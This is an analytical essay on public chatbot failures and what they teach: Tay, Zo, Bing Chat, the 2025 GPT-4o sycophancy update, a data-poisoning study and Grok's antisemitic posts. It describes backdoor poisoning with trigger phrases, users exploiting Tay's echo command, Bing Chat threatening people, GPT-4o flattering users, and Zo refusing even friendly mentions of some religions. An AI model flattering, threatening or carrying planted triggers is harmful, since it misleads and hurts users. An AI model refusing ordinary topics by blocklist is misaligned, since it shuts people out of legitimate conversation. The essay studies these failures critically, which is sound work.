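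Academic papers have taken the same position. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) describes Tay as lacking safeguards against data poisoning but offers no tweets to show that poisoning took place. Rivas and colleagues are more specific in a paper that dates from about 2020 but appeared online in 2025. They write that Tay learned the phrases it parroted after "repeat after me", and that the model trained itself on every new conversation. For the claim about training, they cite Neff and Nagy, who relied on Wang's essay about XiaoIce.

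Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the two remarks are more than twelve hours apart in their own table of tweets.

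## What the case teaches about releasing chatbots that learn from the public

### Who was responsible

Microsoft told the public that Tay would learn from conversation. Miller and colleagues argue that this plan alone gave the company "an additional burden of care" beyond the duties of an ordinary software maker. They consider it reckless to release a program without a clear sense of how it might develop, so a company could not defend itself by saying that nobody can know what such a program will do. They had argued since 2008 that everyone who trains or deploys such software shares responsibility for it, and in 2011 they wrote that they would rather have artificial agents be "boringly predictable".

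Lee had argued that developers cannot foresee every misuse without making mistakes, often in public, and concluded that the public has to take part in the testing. Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can fully predict a system like Tay, but they conclude that developers should keep the public away until they have tested the software in a controlled setting with volunteers. Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted, had not volunteered. Miller and colleagues add that a university review board, which approves research on people, would probably have objected to Tay.

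Lee's claim is true of some misuse, but it is a poor defence of Tay, since ordinary testing should have caught the echo command. Miller and colleagues' argument doesn't fit Tay perfectly either, because if users dictated most of the worst tweets, a chatbot that never learned would have posted them too.

Miller and colleagues ask developers to control the environment in which the software first learns, accept legal oversight by something like a review board, be open about what they do not know, and test and filter more than they would for other software. But testing before release has limited value if, as Miller and colleagues insist, the program changes afterwards, so their demand for live monitoring is more useful. They call it the minimum for the first 24 hours and say it would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. The attackers would also have lost their audience and would not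 have known whether they had succeeded.

To screen Tay's tweets, staff would have had to approve each one before it appeared. Tay posted about 100 a minute, so if each took six seconds to review, ten people could have kept up with the average. Microsoft could easily have afforded that, although replies would have been slow at busy times. Six seconds may be too few, because "It was made up" looks harmless until the reviewer reads the question about the Holocaust that it answered.

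Miller and colleagues prefer the approach of Candid, a social media app whose learning software scored people's posts and held back the worst. Each mistake affected one person's post, and the software never wrote anything itself. But Lee wanted to find out whether young Americans would enjoy talking to a chatbot, and Microsoft could not have learned that from an app like Candid.

Sinders reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument the day after the launch. She argued that designers should expect people to try to break any new machine, much as video game players run into walls to look for glitches. If people can teach a bot to be racist, the bot has a design flaw and its maker is to blame. Sinders assumed that Tay was learning from the questions it received, but Microsoft is to blame even if it wasn't, since it also designed whatever let users dictate tweets. Quinn made the same point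 in a tweet that Neff and Nagy quote, saying that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed.

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's behaviour and personality, each from a different user, posted under Tay hashtags between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and then compared their separate impressions. They found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, an innocent program that reflected the ugliness of the public. Others saw it as a threat and brought up Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

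Neff and Nagy chose tweets that suited their question and gave no totals for the two themes, so their sample can show what kinds of things people said but not how common each view was. Many of the people tweeting were probably reacting to news coverage, since the sample runs for almost two weeks after Microsoft withdrew the bot.

The study is still useful for thinking about blame. People who saw Tay as a victim blamed the users, those who saw it as a threat blamed technology in general, and neither group put much blame on Microsoft's decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, noticed something similar in the press. Most stories at least implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble, but a surprising number gave the impression that Twitter had corrupted a sweet little chatbot. Lee's description of a coordinated attack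 fitted that impression well.

### Zo and the cost of avoiding subjects

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016. It started on the messaging app Kik, where a user who provoked the bot had a much smaller audience than on Twitter. People could also talk to Tay privately. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) noted that even on Twitter, followers could send it direct messages. But the posts that caused the scandal were public tweets.

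Microsoft also had Zo avoid far more subjects. By 2018, a Quartz reporter had found that it would not engage with even friendly mentions of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, although it would discuss Christianity. The Hustle's *Why, though?* sums up the criticism as over-correction, with Zo refusing anything even remotely connected to politics.

A topic blocklist of this kind reacts to words regardless of what the user means by them. A Muslim teenager who mentioned the Qur'an in passing would have got the same response as someone trying to provoke an insult, while a Christian who mentioned church would have had a normal conversation. Microsoft presumably meant the blocklist to protect minorities from abuse, but it shut some of them out.

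The list of blocked subjects did not stop every offensive remark either. In July 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was very violent, during a conversation about healthcare. The list may have covered only what users typed, or Microsoft may have added the subject afterwards. The source of the remark is unknown, but the refusals plainly came from rules Microsoft had chosen. By the company's own standard the caution probably worked, since Zo ran until 2019 without a scandal on Tay's scale.

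### Bing Chat and the effect of long conversations

Microsoft's next notorious chatbot was Bing Chat, which it opened to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI that had learned from an enormous body of text before its release. Within days Bing Chat was threatening and insulting people, and it told a New York Times columnist to leave their spouse.

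Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce a tone the company had not intended. This is plausible, because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If a user steers the talk towards threats or romance, the model has more of the same to continue from. The model itself does not change, and the next user starts afresh. The fault therefore lay mainly in the conversation, so it made sense for Microsoft to limit each session to five exchanges, which it did about ten days after the launch. It later raised the limit to 30.

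Bing Chat could also search the web, which gave the public another way to influence it. A user named Marvin von Hagen posted its hidden instructions on Twitter, and when he later asked the bot what it thought of him, it found his tweet and threatened him. The tweet affected a later conversation even though the model had not learned from it. Anyone looking for signs of online learning in a chatbot that searches the web would first have to rule out search as the cause.

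Bing Chat partly supports Lee's view that use reveals faults, but not the idea that a company needs a full public launch to find them. Microsoft had tried an early version in India, and in November 2022 someone complained on its support forum that the bot was hostile and called its users delusional. If the complaint was genuine, a small trial had revealed the problem more than two months before the launch. Microsoft either missed the report or did not act on it well enough.

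### User ratings and planted documents

One obvious lesson from Tay is to keep live conversation separate from learning, so that nothing users type can change the system until staff have checked it, though this safeguard can fail. OpenAI worked roughly this way in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but still released a version that had learned the wrong thing from users. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

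OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them on measures such as correctness and safety, and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. For the update it discusses, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new score and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding flattery in check.

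This is a clearer case of learning from users than Tay, but the model learned inside the company before release, and from ratings rather than the text of live conversations. It also involved no attack. The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault that came from ordinary users' ratings. Hostile testing would very likely have caught Tay's echo command but probably missed this fault.

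OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, its other measurements looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI sided with the users. Their approval was a weak check, because people who enjoy being agreed with tend to like a model that flatters them, and user ratings had helped cause the flattery. The company later promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the numbers look good.

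People can also influence a model without talking to it, by putting text on the web where developers collect training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how much text such an attack needs. The study, by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is the most thorough test of data poisoning among the cases here.

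The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random fragments of text. The attack counted as a success if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally without it.

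A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016 percent. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, an attack on the same model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

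Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that developers use to turn a finished model into an assistant. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The researchers did not test whether an attack made in the first stage of training survives the safety training that normally follows. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Anthropic also cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more complicated than gibberish. It adds that getting a developer to include the 250 documents is harder for attackers than writing them.

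The attack also differs from what people suppose happened to Tay. It depends on a secret phrase that ordinary users would never type, whereas the trolls on 4chan wanted everybody to see the result. For a subject as widely discussed as the Holocaust, 250 documents might be far too few.

Still, the result gives developers less reason to trust that keeping conversation and learning apart will protect a model. A developer who never trains on live chats can collect planted text from the web months later. The delay does give the developer time to inspect the data and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Anthropic considers this an advantage for defenders, since attackers have to choose their text first.

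### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". It looked like a repeat of Tay on the same platform, and Musk's initial statement that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" added to the resemblance.

xAI gave a more specific cause a few days later, in an apology that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update late on 7 July had accidentally added some outdated instructions to the text that Grok received along with each post. Staff ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human".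 As a result, xAI wrote, Grok put being engaging ahead of its other values and reinforced any hate speech already in the thread.

By this account, Grok's instructions were at fault, and the conversation determined what they led to. An extremist post in a thread drew an extremist reply, but Grok did not carry it over to other people's threads as a learning chatbot might. In that respect, Grok resembled Tay obeying an echo command more than Tay learning from its users, though Grok wrote new abuse in the spirit of what it had been shown instead of repeating a user's exact words. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which instructions about matching a thread's tone do not fully explain.

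The episode soon resurfaced through web search. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes xAI's admission that its new version, Grok 4, had a problem with the question "What is your surname?" Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral joke about "MechaHitler". As with Bing Chat, text that the public had posted reached a later user through a search. xAI responded by changing the instructions again.

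### How quickly the companies acted and how well they explained

| Release | Where the main fault lay | What the company did, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | An echo command, and possibly training data or learning from users | Took it offline after about 16 hours |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Long conversations | Limited their length after about ten days |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Training on user ratings before release | Changed its instructions after about three days and finished restoring the old version after about five |
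| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated instructions that tied replies to the thread | Switched it off on X after about 16 hours |

The two public failures ended soonest, which complicates the advice to keep chatbots off open platforms. Twitter gave Tay's abusers an audience, but it also let reporters and Microsoft see the abuse within hours. When a chatbot flatters someone in a private chat, only that person sees it, and they may like it. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to be sure something was wrong.

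OpenAI could also restore the previous version, so its users were never without a chatbot, but Microsoft had no earlier public version of Tay to return to. If Tay did learn from its users, Microsoft would have needed a copy from before the launch to be sure of removing what users had taught it.

A company that can stop its chatbot at once still has to decide to do so. Miller and colleagues ask whether Microsoft withdrew Tay because of the tweets or because of the outcry. The same question applies to xAI. By its own account, the company noticed Grok's bad replies on the morning of 8 July but did not switch it off until after three in the afternoon, when abusive use was increasing.

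Both OpenAI and xAI named their causes far more precisely than Lee did, though OpenAI needed two attempts. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and Willison called it "relatively thin". The longer post three days later named the new score, gave the dates and admitted that the company had overruled its testers' doubts. Willison compared it to a good report on a computer outage. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures that would let outsiders test it.

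xAI was the most exact, since it gave the time of the update and the wording of the lines it blamed. But its explanation is also the most disputed. xAI had said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model, yet on 12 July Musk wrote, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" for instructions to fix. The two statements can be reconcilable if the outdated lines set off a tendency that the model already had, but xAI did not say so.

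Shortly before the antisemitic posts, xAI had also changed its published instructions for Grok. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI now told the chatbot to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views if there was support for them. This is similar to the first line xAI blamed. PolitiFact points out that Grok had already brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted two months earlier, so the outdated lines can hardly explain all of its record.

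Willison didn't find the line about political correctness that had been blamed in xAI's published history of instructions. That is consistent with xAI's statement that the lines came from a different part of its system. But it means that outsiders have to take the company's word for which instructions Grok was given that day, much as they had to take Lee's word that Tay had a specific vulnerability.
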